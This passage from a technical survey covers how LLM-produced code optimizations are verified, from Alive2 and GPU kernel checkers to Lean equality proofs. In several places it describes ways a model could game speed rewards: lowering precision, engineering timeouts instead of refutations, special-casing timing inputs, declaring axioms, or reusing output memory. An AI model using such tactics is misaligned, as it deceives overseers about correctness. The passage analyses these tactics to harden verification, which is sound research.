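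A strict check instead limits how many rewrites can be used. For LLM-Vectorizer, which rewrites loops to process several elements at once, Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs, according to Ye and colleagues. Chain of Verification, presented at the CGO compiler conference in 2026, is meant to recover some of the lost rewrites. It discards candidates that have syntax errors or give different results in trial runs, then sends the rest to Alive2. If Alive2 can't prove a candidate correct or incorrect, the compiler can still use it with added runtime checks. On 151 benchmark loops, this increased the share of loops vectorized by 13.9% over LLVM and 10.6% over GCC.

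A run-time check has to cover only the inputs that occur, which is much easier than a proof for all possible inputs, but it takes time on every run. Chain of Verification reduces that time by grouping checks and running them in parallel. A speed reward would have to include the time these checks take, as it would for PET's corrections to tensor programs.

### What a copy earns

The table shows the score for three kinds of output under each scoring rule. The third column covers only the final answer, and the last column uses the sample values above (U = 3 and γ = 2).

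| Output | SuperCoder in training | SuperCoder in evaluation | Model-Correctness in training | Model-Latency in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite that fails the check | 0 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| Unchanged copy | 1 | 1 | 2 to 3 | 0 |
| Accepted rewrite, twice as fast | 2 | 2 | 2 to 4 | 0.25 |

In SuperCoder's training, a rewrite that would be 1.2 times as fast has a higher expected reward than a copy of the original code only if it passes more than 83% of the time. This discourages small, risky edits, which is useful when the check consists of nine tests. In Model-Latency's training, a failed rewrite scores no lower than a copy, so the model doesn't risk a lower reward by attempting one. That is reasonable only if the check is strong and the original code is available as a fallback.

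Giving no reward for copies is not what stopped the model from copying, though. Model-Correctness returned only 59 copies out of 4,386, even though copies had received more than half of the maximum reward for a final answer. By then it had imitated thousands of real optimizations and could usually get a higher reward by attempting one.

Copying the input is the right answer when the code is already as fast as it can be. *Efficiency Hallucination* (2026) argues that benchmarks encourage models to bluff here. A model gets no credit for leaving optimal code alone, while a pointless rewrite carries no penalty and may look faster because of timing noise. SuperCoder's evaluation has this flaw, since a failed rewrite and a copy both score 1 and timing noise can push a rewrite's score higher. LLM-VeriOpt uses a fixed latency estimate, so noise can't raise the reward and a pointless rewrite only wastes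 solver time.

A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that a model optimizes well unless researchers also count how many accepted outputs are copies of the input. In SuperCoder, the untrained model passed the tests on 61% of programs, but no more than about a quarter of its outputs were faster than GCC's code. By a rough estimate, then, at least a third of its outputs were correct but no faster. The model passed none of the tests when Wei and colleagues removed GCC's assembly from the prompt, which suggests that many of those outputs were copies or near-copies of it. The trained model also passed none without the assembly, so it too depends on having GCC's code to edit.

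Counting exact copies misses outputs that change the code without speeding it up, such as by renaming a variable or reordering two instructions. Of Model-Latency's outputs, 88.3% were verified and different from the input. By the team's estimate, 84.3% were also faster, and the other 4% were not.

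## Where equivalence checkers stop on loops, memory and GPU kernels

SuperCoder relied on tests because existing equivalence checkers could not handle the loops in its assembly programs. Solvers work well on short code without loops because it can be translated into a single finite formula. But a loop can run any number of times, two pointers can refer to overlapping memory, and the threads of a GPU kernel can run in any order. Checkers for such code have to limit the inputs they cover or make assumptions about them, and sometimes they cannot determine whether two programs are equivalent.

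### Loops that agree up to a bound

This reference program adds up n numbers:

```c
unsigned s = 0;
for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
    s += a[i];
```

Suppose a candidate changes the loop condition to `i < n && i < 8`. It gives the right sum for arrays of up to eight numbers, but in longer arrays it ignores every number after the eighth. On a million numbers it does only eight additions, so its measured speedup is very large.

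Bounded unrolling, the method Alive2 uses for loops, replaces the loop with k copies of its body and ignores inputs that need more iterations. If k is 8, the solver finds no counterexample to this candidate, which proves it correct, but only for arrays of up to eight numbers. Raising k to 9 immediately produces a counterexample, such as an array of nine numbers whose last is 1.

A checker with a higher bound still misses errors that appear only after more iterations. If the candidate instead keeps `i` in a single byte, it matches the reference on inputs of up to 255 numbers but loops forever on longer ones, because the byte returns to 0 after 255. The solver would need 256 copies of the loop body to find this error, and proof time can grow exponentially with the number of copies.

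### Invariants that relate two loops

A proof for arrays of any length works by induction. It needs a relational invariant, a statement about the variables of both programs that is true when their loops start and stays true as they run. If the invariant also implies equal results at the end, the programs are equivalent.

Churchill, Padon and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking*, work through two functions that flip every bit in an array of 32-bit integers. The first uses a counter i and flips one integer per pass. The second flips two at a time, after dealing with one separately if the length is odd. In simplified form, the second is:

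```c
if (left % 2 == 1) { *p = ~*p; p++; left--; }
while (left > 0) {
    *(long *)p = ~*(long *)p;    /* two integers */
    p += 2;
    left -= 2;
}
```

Here are matching moments from a run of both functions on five integers:

| i in the first function | Bytes p has moved in the second | left in the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 |

In every row, p has moved 4i bytes and left equals the array's length minus i. The invariant consists of these two equations and three more facts: i is at most the length, left is even, and both functions have made the same changes to memory. (The paper calls the evenness of left unnecessary, but without it the proof cannot rule out that the second function flips two integers when only one remains.) The solver then has to prove three things:

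1. The invariant holds when the second function reaches its loop. By then i is 0 if the length is even and 1 if it is odd.
2. Two passes of the first loop and one pass of the second preserve it.
3. The two loops stop together, because i reaches the length exactly when left reaches 0.

Each step concerns a piece of code without loops, which a solver can handle, and together they cover every length.

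An automatic checker has to find the invariant itself. *Data-driven equivalence checking* (Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues, 2013) describes one that does this with test runs. The checker records the variables of both programs at matching points, as in the table above, and looks for equations that fit every record. The solver then tries to prove them. If all the tests used five integers, "left = 5 − i" would fit, but the solver would reject it because it is false for other lengths. Badly chosen tests can therefore prevent a proof but can't make a wrong program pass.

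The checker also has to decide which moments in the two programs' runs match. According to the 2019 paper, earlier automated methods needed a fixed relationship between the number of passes each loop makes. They fail on this example because n passes of the second loop correspond to either 2n or 2n + 1 passes of the first, depending on the length. Churchill and colleagues' checker guesses a condition such as "p has moved 4i bytes" and pairs up the moments in the test runs where it holds. It uses these pairs to work out which stretches of the two programs correspond, learns the invariants, and has the solver check that no other combination of paths is possible. If one guess fails, it tries another, and if all fail, it returns "unknown".

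This checker proved that GCC and Clang had correctly vectorized 56 loops derived from the Test Suite for Vectorizing Compilers (TSVC). It also verified the handwritten `strlen` in the GNU C Library, which measures the length of a string. The code reads eight bytes at a time and uses a subtraction and a few bit operations to detect whether any of them is zero. *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (Dutta, 2022), a set of slides about the paper, reproduces the source code.

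These proofs took a lot of computing and ran in parallel on many cloud machines. The released version, *pldi19 equivalence checker*, uses one processor core and can reliably check `strlen` but only some of the TSVC loops.

In *Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client*, Churchill, Sharma and colleagues (2017) used a bounded check to guide a search through many candidates and an unbounded proof to decide whether to accept the result. They optimized 13 C library functions this way for Native Client, a system in Google's Chrome browser that isolated untrusted code.

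### Overlapping pointers and conditional correctness

Consider a loop that sets `a[i] = b[i] + 1` for each i. A vectorized candidate reads eight elements of b, adds 1 to each, and writes eight elements of a. The two versions agree if a and b are separate arrays. But suppose that a starts one element after b in the same block of memory, so that `a[0]` is also `b[1]`:

| Memory | First four elements |
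|---|---|
| Before | 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| After the original loop | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| After the vectorized loop | 5, 6, 1, 1 |

When arrays overlap in memory, the original loop can read values it has just written, while the vectorized loop has already read the old ones. In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) used Alive2 to check code that a language model had vectorized. Alive2 returned this kind of overlap as a counterexample, and they excluded it by declaring the arrays as separate objects.

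Overlaps also make proofs slow. Even if any two pointers either match exactly or don't overlap at all, ten pointers can coincide in 115,975 ways. *Blackbox equivalence checking of program optimizations* (Churchill, 2019) introduces alias relationship mining, which helps checkers scale to larger problems of this sort.

The vectorized loop is conditionally correct, meaning it matches the reference program on inputs that meet a stated precondition, here that the arrays don't overlap. *Conditionally Correct Superoptimization* (Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues, 2015) describes a superoptimizer that looks for such conditions and proves equivalence under them, including for code with loops. It combines test runs, solver queries and abstract interpretation, which works out facts that hold on every run of a program. Its x86 programs were often several times as fast as those from production compilers.

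An optimizer that chooses its own precondition could pick a useless one. Under the condition that n is 0, a function that returns 0 is a correct replacement for the summing loop. The person who sets the task can prevent this by fixing the condition in advance. Alternatively, the program can test the condition each time it runs, as Ye and colleagues suggest:

> h(x) = g(x) if P(x) holds, and f(x) otherwise

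Here f is the reference program, g is the specialized version and P is the condition. The combined program h is correct on every input, whatever P is. If the speed measurement covers all of h on realistic inputs, a condition that rarely holds earns no reward.

### What Alive2 refuted after the tests had passed

Taneja and colleagues asked GPT-4 to vectorize the 149 loops in their version of TSVC. In their full pipeline, the model also receives Clang's explanation for failing to vectorize the loop. A tester then runs the original and the new code on random arrays. If the outputs differ, the model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times.

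The verification experiment generated up to 100 versions of each loop. For 125 of the 149 loops, at least one version passed the tests, and these loops went to Alive2. When Alive2 ran out of time or memory, the researchers first unrolled the original loop in the C source, leaving out unnecessary exit checks. Then, for loops whose iterations don't depend on each other, they checked each array element separately.

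| Check | Programs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 149 | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| Alive2 alone | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| After unrolling in C | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| One element at a time | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |

The 38.2% acceptance rate comes from the 57 proved programs. It is more worrying that Alive2 refuted 37 of the programs that passed the tests, or 30% of them.

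Some of these errors may never affect a user. In one refuted program, the original loop reads `c[i]` only if `b[i]` is zero or negative, while GPT-4's version reads eight elements of `c` every time and discards those it doesn't need. The extra reads can cause undefined behavior, such as when `c` is shorter than the other arrays, but the two programs may always produce the same results if the arrays are of equal length.

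The 57 proofs assume that the arrays don't overlap and that the number of passes is a multiple of the number of elements the vectorized loop handles at once. They also unroll the vectorized loop only once, so they generally cover one group of eight elements and can miss errors that appear later. For example, another loop in the collection multiplies the elements of b by 2, 4, 6 and so on. A correct vectorized version starts with the even multipliers from 2 to 16 and adds 16 to each after every group. A candidate that omitted this addition would get the first eight results right and the ninth wrong. It would pass a one-group proof, but a test on an array longer than eight elements would almost certainly reject it.

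The programs proved equivalent were up to 9.4 times as fast as code from GCC, Clang or Intel's compiler. The large gains mostly came from loops that the compilers did not vectorize because they could not rule out a dependence between iterations. On loops that compilers vectorize easily, GPT-4's code was often slower than the compilers' code.

*VecTrans* (2025) similarly runs tests and then a formal check, but its language model rewrites the source code so that an ordinary compiler can vectorize it. It feeds counterexamples from failed candidates back to the model.

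### Rules for whole loops in HEC

Equality saturation can compare loops without unrolling them up to a fixed bound. *HEC* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts both programs into one e-graph and applies rewrite rules until the programs are in the same equivalence class or no rule adds anything new. It has 62 fixed rules for arithmetic and logic. It generates loop rules to suit the code, because unrolling a loop four times needs a different rule from unrolling it twice. For example, it can take a loop that handles two elements per pass and a second loop that handles the leftovers, and merge them into a single loop. An SMT solver checks that the loops' start and end points fit together.

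HEC verified most of the loop transformations that the MLIR compiler had applied to a standard set of numerical programs, usually within a minute. It also exposed two kinds of compiler error:

- One loop ran from n + 10 up to 2n, so for n = 5 it should not have run at all. After the compiler unrolled it, it ran once.
- One program copied each array element into the next position, then added 1 to every element except the first. If the array starts with 7, the result should be 7, 8, 8, 8. The compiler merged the two loops, which gave 7, 8, 9, 10.

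Yin and colleagues say that HEC never declares two inequivalent programs equivalent, but they assume its rules are correct. As with other e-graph optimizers, one faulty rule could let wrong programs pass.

HEC can also reject correct programs. When it runs out of rules, it reports that the programs are not equivalent, even though it has no input on which they differ. Anyone who uses HEC in a training loop should treat that result as "unknown". Otherwise, the model may learn to avoid correct optimizations that HEC has no rule for.

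### Thread order, races and barriers in GPU kernels

A GPU kernel runs on hundreds or thousands of threads grouped into blocks, and the threads in a block share a small, fast memory. Suppose four threads in a block compute the softmax of four numbers. Each thread calculates the exponential of one number and stores it in shared memory. Each then adds up all four stored values and divides its own by the total. Between the storing and the adding, the threads need a barrier, an instruction that makes every thread wait until the others have reached it.

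Deleting the barrier saves time, but one thread may then read a value before another has written it. This is a data race, in which two threads access the same location, at least one writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. Tests can easily miss a race because the threads may happen to run in a harmless order every time. Testing every order isn't feasible, since four threads with ten steps each can interleave in about 4.7 × 10²¹ ways.

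Any data race involves just two threads, so GPUVerify, a tool from 2012, uses a solver to prove that two arbitrary threads can't make conflicting memory accesses between one barrier and the next. If no pair can conflict, the order in which the threads run between barriers doesn't affect the result. But GPUVerify doesn't compare the kernel with a reference program, so a kernel that does nothing would pass.

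Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present Volta in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* and describe it as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta runs a kernel on symbols instead of numbers, in one simple thread order, and checks for races and deadlocks (threads waiting for each other forever). The team proved, and partly checked with a proof assistant, that if Volta finds neither, every other thread order gives the same result. Volta then compares the formula this run produced for each output with the reference program's formula.

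Volta treats the numbers as exact real numbers. Optimized kernels nearly always add numbers in a different order from the reference, so a check for identical bits would reject almost all of them. Exact arithmetic also lets Volta verify the softmax used in FlashAttention, a fast method for part of a language model's computation. This version subtracts the largest input M before taking exponentials:

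> exp(xᵢ − M) ÷ Σ exp(xⱼ − M) = exp(xᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(xⱼ)

The two sides are mathematically equal because exp(−M) cancels. But in single precision, if an input is 100, its exponential is too large to represent, so the right-hand side gives NaN while the left-hand side works normally.

Volta took less than three minutes to check the formulas for each kernel in the evaluation. It verified three matrix multiplication kernels written by Claude Code and a convolution kernel that other language models had optimized over 13 rounds. It rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. The rejected kernels omit barriers because older GPUs ran certain groups of threads in step, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

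Some of Volta's simplifications would be risky under a speed reward. Volta ignores conversions between number formats, so a kernel that calculated in lower precision than the task required would pass. Lowering the precision in this way was the most common exploit in *SOL-ExecBench*. Volta also assumes that all blocks of a kernel behave alike and checks only the first. In one of its matrix multiplication tasks, which has 4,096 blocks, a candidate would pass even if every block but the first stopped immediately. Comparing the candidate's complete output with the reference once would catch this, so a reward based on Volta should include ordinary tests as well as the proof.

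Volta also needs array sizes, memory addresses and branch decisions to be known in advance, and it doesn't support square roots. In *LARK* (2026), language models write proofs about GPU kernels, including a proof that each kernel is free of data races, and the proof assistant Lean checks them. Nine of ten kernels adapted from production software passed. The tenth, a softmax kernel from the llm.c project, had a real data race that comparing outputs could not reveal, because the kernel discards the value involved.

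### Random tests with a bound on the error

Mirage, a superoptimizer for tensor programs from 2024, relies on random tests but can limit the chance that a wrong program passes. Instead of floating-point numbers, it uses whole numbers modulo a prime p, for which arithmetic is exact. Suppose both programs only add, subtract and multiply, so that each output is a polynomial in the inputs. If two outputs are different polynomials of degree at most d modulo p, then

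> chance that they agree on a random input ≤ d ÷ p

With degree 20 and a prime near two billion, the chance is about one in a hundred million, and more tests reduce it further. Mirage extends the idea to programs with division and limited use of exponentials.

This test is stronger than comparing floating-point outputs because it needs no tolerance that a candidate could exploit. Its bound also holds for every wrong candidate, however the optimizer found it, provided that the test inputs are drawn after the candidate is fixed. But the candidate may use only the permitted operations, because a branch that returned the right answer for some inputs and 0 for the rest would not be a low-degree polynomial. Like Volta, Mirage ignores rounding, so its candidates need a separate accuracy check.

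### AsmEvo's comparison with the original binary

Sometimes the only reference is a compiled kernel with no source code. In *AsmEvo*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 edit the assembly of AMD GPU kernels, giving them 12 hours per kernel. The system runs every candidate and the original on the same inputs, and times a candidate only if the outputs agree. For kernels with complicated inputs, it records a real call from an application, including the contents of memory, and replays it. It also surrounds memory buffers with known values to detect writes outside them.

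The agents sped up 29 of 30 kernels from KernelBench, with a geometric mean speedup of 35% over all 30. They also sped up all eight production kernels, by 0.7% to 34%. On KernelBench, only 5.1% of candidates passed the checks and improved on the best version so far.

Liu and colleagues call this reward signal "non-hackable" because incorrect candidates never reach the timing stage. But they also describe the equivalence as empirical and limited to the inputs they tried, so a candidate that is wrong on other inputs can still earn a reward. The tolerance can also let wrong outputs pass. Floating-point outputs must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9999 with the original's, and no output may differ by more than 0.001. Doubling every output leaves the cosine similarity at 1, so a softmax kernel that did this would pass on any row whose correct outputs are all below 0.001, which can happen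 on very long rows. AsmEvo's agents make small edits to existing code, which are less likely to cause such errors than writing a kernel from scratch, but the checks would not rule these errors out.

### Two audits of accepted kernels

One of the faulty softmax kernels in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* processes a row in fixed-size blocks and fills unused places with 0. Since the exponential of 0 is 1, each unused place adds 1 to the total. For a row of three zeros in a block of four places, each output is 1/4 instead of 1/3. The kernel passed all ten tests with regular row lengths, such as 256, which leave no unused places. It failed six of ten tests with deliberately awkward lengths, such as 3.

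Dipankar Sarkar, the study's author, planted these faults, so the study gives no error rate for real kernels. It also reports that an ordinary benchmark test passes every faulty kernel, which is hard to believe for some of them. One kernel omits a factor of 0.5 from GELU, a function used in neural networks, which doubles every output. For an input of 1, it returns about 1.68 instead of 0.84, far outside KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01.

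Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined real model output. They took 2,638 kernels from a public collection, all with a recorded speedup, which they used as the sign that the original system had accepted them. Their verifier ran checks for different kinds of failure, including these:

| Kind of failure | Share of applicable kernels |
|---|---|
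| Returns an ordinary number where the reference gives NaN or infinity | 34.2% |
| Fails on arrays of another shape | 18.1% |
| Keeps a running total in too low a precision | 13.8% |
| Gives different results on repeated runs | 4.9% |

62.1% of the kernels failed at least one check. The often-quoted 39.5% failed a check that involves no tolerance, so an overly strict limit on rounding errors cannot explain these failures.

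Most of that 39.5% comes from the first row, the check for NaN and infinity. Without it, the figure drops to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha argue that these kernels were meant as exact replacements, and that hiding a NaN can turn a visible training failure into silently corrupted data. That is a fair reason to require matching behavior, but the kernels' developers may never have intended to support such inputs. Shah and Shrestha also traced 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 plainly broken, eight dependent on the choice of tolerance, and seven outside the audit's scope. The 39.5% therefore measures how often kernels break a strict contract and probably overstates how often they give wrong answers on ordinary data.

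Some of the failures directly caused the speedup. One matrix multiplication kernel, recorded as 4.04 times as fast as the reference, returned the same piece of memory on every call, so a second call overwrote the first result. A test that checks each result before making the next call would not detect this error.

KernelBench's usual test accepted 1,487 kernels that the new verifier rejected, and rejected only 14 that the verifier accepted. With a tighter tolerance, the test still accepted 1,263 kernels that the verifier rejected. Tightening the tolerance doesn't help catch kernels that fail on other shapes or reuse their output memory, because the test doesn't cover those cases.

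### How a reward should treat each verdict

| Verdict | What it establishes | Suitable reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The candidate is correct on every input that meets the checker's assumptions | Full speed reward, if the assumptions hold in use |
| Refuted | The candidate is wrong on a known input | None, and the input joins the tests |
| Proved up to a bound | The candidate is correct on inputs within the bound | Speed reward only if real inputs stay within the bound |
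| Unknown | Nothing about correctness | None |

A bounded proof can still be useful for longer inputs if tests cover them. Tests on long arrays would catch the candidate that adds only eight numbers and the one that doesn't update its multipliers. But this combination has the same weakness as testing alone, since a candidate that fails only on rare, long inputs can pass both.

An "unknown" verdict is harder to reward well. The system keeps the original code when it can't decide, but giving an undecided candidate the same reward as an unchanged copy could train the model to write code whose mistakes are hard to find. Under SuperCoder's formula, that reward is 1. Suppose a rewrite is twice as fast and has a 40% chance of being correct. If the checker always reaches a verdict, the expected reward is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so copying is the better choice. But if the model could write its code so that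 errors lead to a timeout instead of a counterexample, the expected reward would be 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, which is more than the reward for copying.

Leaving undecided candidates out of training has a similar effect. An undecided candidate should therefore earn no more than a refuted one. LLM-VeriOpt's final training stage gives both a reward of 0.

The rule rejects some correct, fast candidates because the checker can't decide them, and a model trained this way will avoid code that is hard to verify. Better checking reduces both problems without loosening the rule. Taneja and colleagues cut the number of undecided programs from 82 to 31 by simplifying the queries they sent to Alive2. Another way is to require the optimizer to supply a proof with each candidate and reject any candidate without one.

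## Faster rewrites with machine-checked proofs in Lean

Ye and colleagues give a coding agent a function written in Lean, and the agent must return a faster function with a proof that the two give the same result on every input. The agent can write a completely new algorithm, which an optimizer with fixed rewrite rules can't do. The proof covers inputs of any size, unlike a bounded checker, which covers only a limited number of loop iterations.

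In Lean, the agent writes a proof as a script of commands, such as "use induction on this list". Lean expands the script into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning. If the proof is wrong or incomplete, Lean reports the error or the part still missing, and the agent can try again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs suits language models because the checker rejects anything they make up.

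The program `return 0` wins when an optimizer scores only speed, but it can't pass this test. To use it in place of a function that counts the even numbers in a list, the agent would have to prove that no list contains an even number, which is false because the list [4] contains one.

### From an exponential search to a table

One function in the study finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. This length is the largest number of items that can be picked in list order so that each is greater than the one before. For the list 3, 1, 2, 5, the answer is 3, from the subsequence 1, 2, 5.

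The reference program goes through the list and tries both taking and skipping each item. It can take an item only if the item is greater than the last one it took. If the list is already in increasing order, the program can take every item, so a list of n items leads to 2ⁿ branches, or about a billion for 30 items.

The agent's version works backward from the end of the list and fills in a table. Each entry is the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts at that item:

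| Item | Greater items after it, with their entries | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 5 (entry 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 1 | 2 (entry 2), 5 (entry 1) | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 3 | 5 (entry 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The answer is the largest entry, 3. For 30 items, this takes 465 table lookups. On the 261 inputs used for timing, the running time fell from 1.424 seconds to 0.00032 seconds, a speedup of 4,468 times. The speedup depends heavily on list length, because each extra item can double the reference program's work.

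Ye and colleagues describe the proof as the hard part, because the two programs organize the work differently. The reference keeps track of the remaining list and the last item taken, while the table is organized by position. The agent linked them with a lemma. Let search(L, p) be the reference's result for a list L when the last item taken was p, and let query(T, p) be the largest entry in table T among items greater than p, or 0 if there are none. If nothing has come before, p is "none" and every item qualifies. The lemma is

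> for every list L and every p: query(table(L), p) = search(L, p)

The proof is by induction on the list:

1. If L is empty, both sides are 0.
2. Otherwise, L is an item x followed by a shorter list R, and the proof can assume the lemma for R. If x is greater than p, the reference returns the larger of 1 + search(R, x) and search(R, p). The table gives the larger of 1 + query(table(R), x) and query(table(R), p). By the lemma for R, these are the same two numbers.
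3. If x is not greater than p, both programs ignore x. That leaves search(R, p) and query(table(R), p), which are equal by the lemma for R.

The lemma has to cover every p because taking x changes the last item from p to x. If it covered only the program's starting case, where p is "none", the second step would fail.

### Four checks before acceptance

A valid proof is useful only if it concerns the right programs. The acceptance checker therefore puts the agent's work into a fresh copy of the repository and applies four checks:

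1. Every existing definition must stay identical, byte for byte. Otherwise, the agent could change the reference program to `return 0` and then prove, correctly, that its own `return 0` is equal to it.
2. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so the agent could otherwise declare the equality itself as an axiom. This check also rejects `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof.
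3. The candidate may not use annotations that make the compiler run different code from the definition in the proof. With such an annotation, the agent could submit an exact copy of the reference, prove the equality in one line and have the computer run something fast and wrong.
4. The proof may not use `native_decide`, a command that establishes a statement by compiling and running it. A compiler bug could then turn a false statement into a theorem.

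The checker also rejects definitions that would change what equality means for the types involved. In a separate step, it registers the theorem with Lean's compiler, which replaces calls to the reference with calls to the candidate. The checker then confirms that the whole repository still builds.

If the agent can't finish a proof, the failure doesn't show whether the candidate is wrong or the proof just needs another idea. The agent may then give up a fast algorithm for a slower one that is easier to prove correct. Ye and colleagues suggest measuring this effect by running agents with and without the proof requirement, but have not yet done so.

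### Results on 189 functions

The 189 functions come from Verina, a benchmark for writing verified code. Ye and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.6 Sol model, and the agent never saw the timing inputs. It found faster versions of 135 functions on the first attempt and 21 of the remaining 54 on the second, for a total of 156.

The geometric mean speedup over all 189 functions was a factor of 1.851, counting those without an improvement as 1, and the median was 1.117. Thirty-eight functions became more than twice as fast, but 85 of the 156 improved functions sped up by a factor of 1.25 or less. The largest speedup, a factor of 128,292, came from replacing a loop of additions with a formula. By a rough calculation, the geometric mean would have been about 1.74 without that improvement.

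Other large gains came from references that their authors had written for clarity instead of speed:

- One reference found a square root by counting upward until the square was too large. The agent called a fast library function instead, which was 21 times as fast.
- Another built a sequence by adding to the end of a list. Switching to an array made it 125 times as fast, and the proof only had to relate each array to the corresponding list.
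- A third looked for an item that makes up more than half of a list by counting every item first. The agent's version stops as soon as one count passes half the length, and was 3.7 times as fast. The proof uses the fact that two different items can't both make up more than half.

For code that someone has already optimized, the median is a better guide than the mean to what an agent could achieve. Some of the smallest gains may be timing noise, because any measured speedup above 1 counted as an improvement. Ye and colleagues reduced the noise by timing each pair of programs nine times on one processor and alternating which ran first.

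### Seventeen migrated applications

Lean has few real applications to optimize, so Ye and colleagues built Aqueduct, a system of agents that translates C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean. They chose 17 of the translated programs, including a build system and a documentation generator, and let the agent decide which functions to rewrite. It produced 92 proved rewrites. They timed each complete program on three typical scenarios, 51 in total.

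| Comparison | Functions that were faster | Median speed ratio | Scenarios that were faster | Average speed ratio (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized Lean and translated Lean | 92 of 92 | 1.402 | 47 of 51 | 1.120 |
| Optimized Lean and the original | 15 of 92 | 0.217 | 3 of 51 | 0.148 |
| Translated Lean and the original | 12 of 92 | 0.120 | 3 of 51 | 0.132 |

The rewritten functions were 1.864 times as fast on average (geometric mean), but the complete programs ran only 12% faster. This would be expected if those functions originally took about 23% of the running time. In that case, even reducing their running time to zero would make the programs only 30% faster. Which functions are rewritten therefore matters as much as how well the agent rewrites them.

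The optimized programs still took nearly seven times as long as the originals, so someone who already has the C or Rust version would gain nothing by switching. The study shows that agents can optimize realistic code with proofs, but it does not yet show that the results are worth using.

In a few cases the Lean version became faster than the original. A function in Cheat, a Go program, cleans up the same search tags again for every item in a collection, and the Lean version at first did the same. The agent moved this step out of the loop in the Lean function, which went from 0.37 to 2.01 times the speed of the Go one. The same change would presumably speed up the Go code too.

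Another function in Cheat shows why the proof matters even for a simple edit. It builds a list of items with distinct titles by removing any earlier item with the same title before adding a new one. Given A, B and a second version of A, it returns B followed by the new A. A single forward pass that remembers which titles it has seen could be faster, but it would keep the old A, and tests without repeated titles would miss the error. The agent's version goes through the list backward, which keeps the right items in the right order, and is 1.46 times as fast as the original.

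### Timing inputs and guarded special cases

Showing an optimizer the test inputs is dangerous when tests decide whether a candidate is correct, because the optimizer can store the answers. Ye and colleagues cite Jitskit, a system that builds software for a particular workload. It produced an apparent sixfold speedup by regenerating the test values instead of storing them.

If an agent must prove that its program equals the reference, knowing the timing inputs can affect which inputs it makes fast, but can't help it pass with a wrong program. The agent can write a specialized version, g, and prove that it equals the reference, f, whenever some condition P holds. As with conditionally correct programs, a guard that runs f when P fails makes the replacement correct on every input.

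Suppose f sorts a list and the timing inputs are mostly sorted already. The agent can let P be "the list is in order" and let g return the list unchanged. If testing P takes time c, P holds on a share q of calls, and f and g take the same time on every call, then

> average time = c + q × (time of g) + (1 − q) × (time of f)

The guard saves time only if q × (time of f − time of g) is greater than c, where q is the fraction of calls on which P holds and c is the time the test takes. If f takes 100 microseconds, g takes 1 and the test takes 10, P has to hold on more than about 10% of calls. If the calling code guarantees that P always holds, the agent can use g alone and skip the test.

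Revealing the timing inputs doesn't endanger correctness, but it can distort the speed score. The agent could make P "the input is one of the timing inputs" and let g look up a stored answer. If it can prove each stored answer correct, the candidate is a valid replacement and looks extremely fast, but in real use, where P almost never holds, it is slightly slower than the reference. The evaluator can prevent this by showing the agent a sample and timing the candidate on other inputs of the same kind.

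### What the equality proof leaves out

The theorem is about Lean definitions, but the computer runs machine code, so the guarantee holds only if Lean's compiler, its runtime system and the hardware all work correctly.

The study also excludes functions that read files, use a network or call code in other languages, because Lean does not define what those operations do. Ye and colleagues suggest modeling such a program as a function from the responses it receives to the requests it sends. Concurrent programs would need a different definition of equivalence, one that covers the orders in which their threads can run.

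For the migrated applications, the largest gap is that no proof covers the translation into Lean. Aqueduct checks a translation by running it and the original program on the same inputs. Three agents translate each program separately, other agents write tests to expose errors, and a fixed program selects the best translation and the repairs to keep.

Aqueduct's translations of 40 programs passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed, compared with 68.2% for a single agent. For the 7zip archiver, the figure was 62.7%. Any error in a translation becomes part of the reference program, and the proof then requires the agent to preserve it.

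*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) shows how badly this step can go without such a comparison. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping servers consistent. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

Equality also covers only a function's result, not how the function computes it. A candidate can use much more memory than the reference and still equal it. A function that compares a password with a guess often examines every character on purpose, so that its running time doesn't reveal how many were right. A version that stops at the first mismatch returns the same answer for every input, so Lean would accept a proof that the two are equal, and a speed reward would favor the less secure version.

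Lean doesn't check the speedup either. A proof can show that one algorithm takes fewer steps than another, but the algorithm with fewer steps can still be slower in practice. The speed score therefore depends on timing measurements, which are noisy.

### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, few projects had the time or expertise for proofs like these. CompCert took about three person-years, and seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, also took years of expert work.

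In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported a much larger effort, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The team started from 239 existing test programs that feed random data to the libraries. Claude proved that each would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input under 64 megabytes. Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs.

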